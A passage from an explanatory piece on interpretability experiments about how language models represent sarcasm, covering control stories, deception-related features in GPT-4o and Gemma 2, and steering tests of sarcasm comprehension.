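PragMega+ has pairs like the first two rows. The experimenter would also need rainy stories with a neutral remark, in case the feature reacts to bad weather rather than sarcasm. Stories written by people would be safer than machine-written ones, because the hidden-state differences that Mahato and colleagues found in synthetic sarcasm seemed to come from its predictable wording.

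The last row may help explain why models call lies ironic. Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o, separate from its sarcasm features, for conversations in which one character deceives another. Vetter and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 for traps and false pretences. These models may therefore represent lying and sarcasm differently. If Amy's lie activated the deception feature but not the sarcasm features, and the model still called it ironic, the error would come from how the model uses the distinction when it answers.

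Steering could then show whether a model uses a feature to understand sarcasm as well as to write it. An experimenter would weaken the feature while the model reads a story in which someone says "Lovely weather" in the rain, then ask the model what the speaker meant. If the model took the remark literally but still answered other questions about the story correctly, the feature would be part of how it understands sarcasm. Strengthening the feature should make the model interpret the same words as sarcastic on a sunny day.
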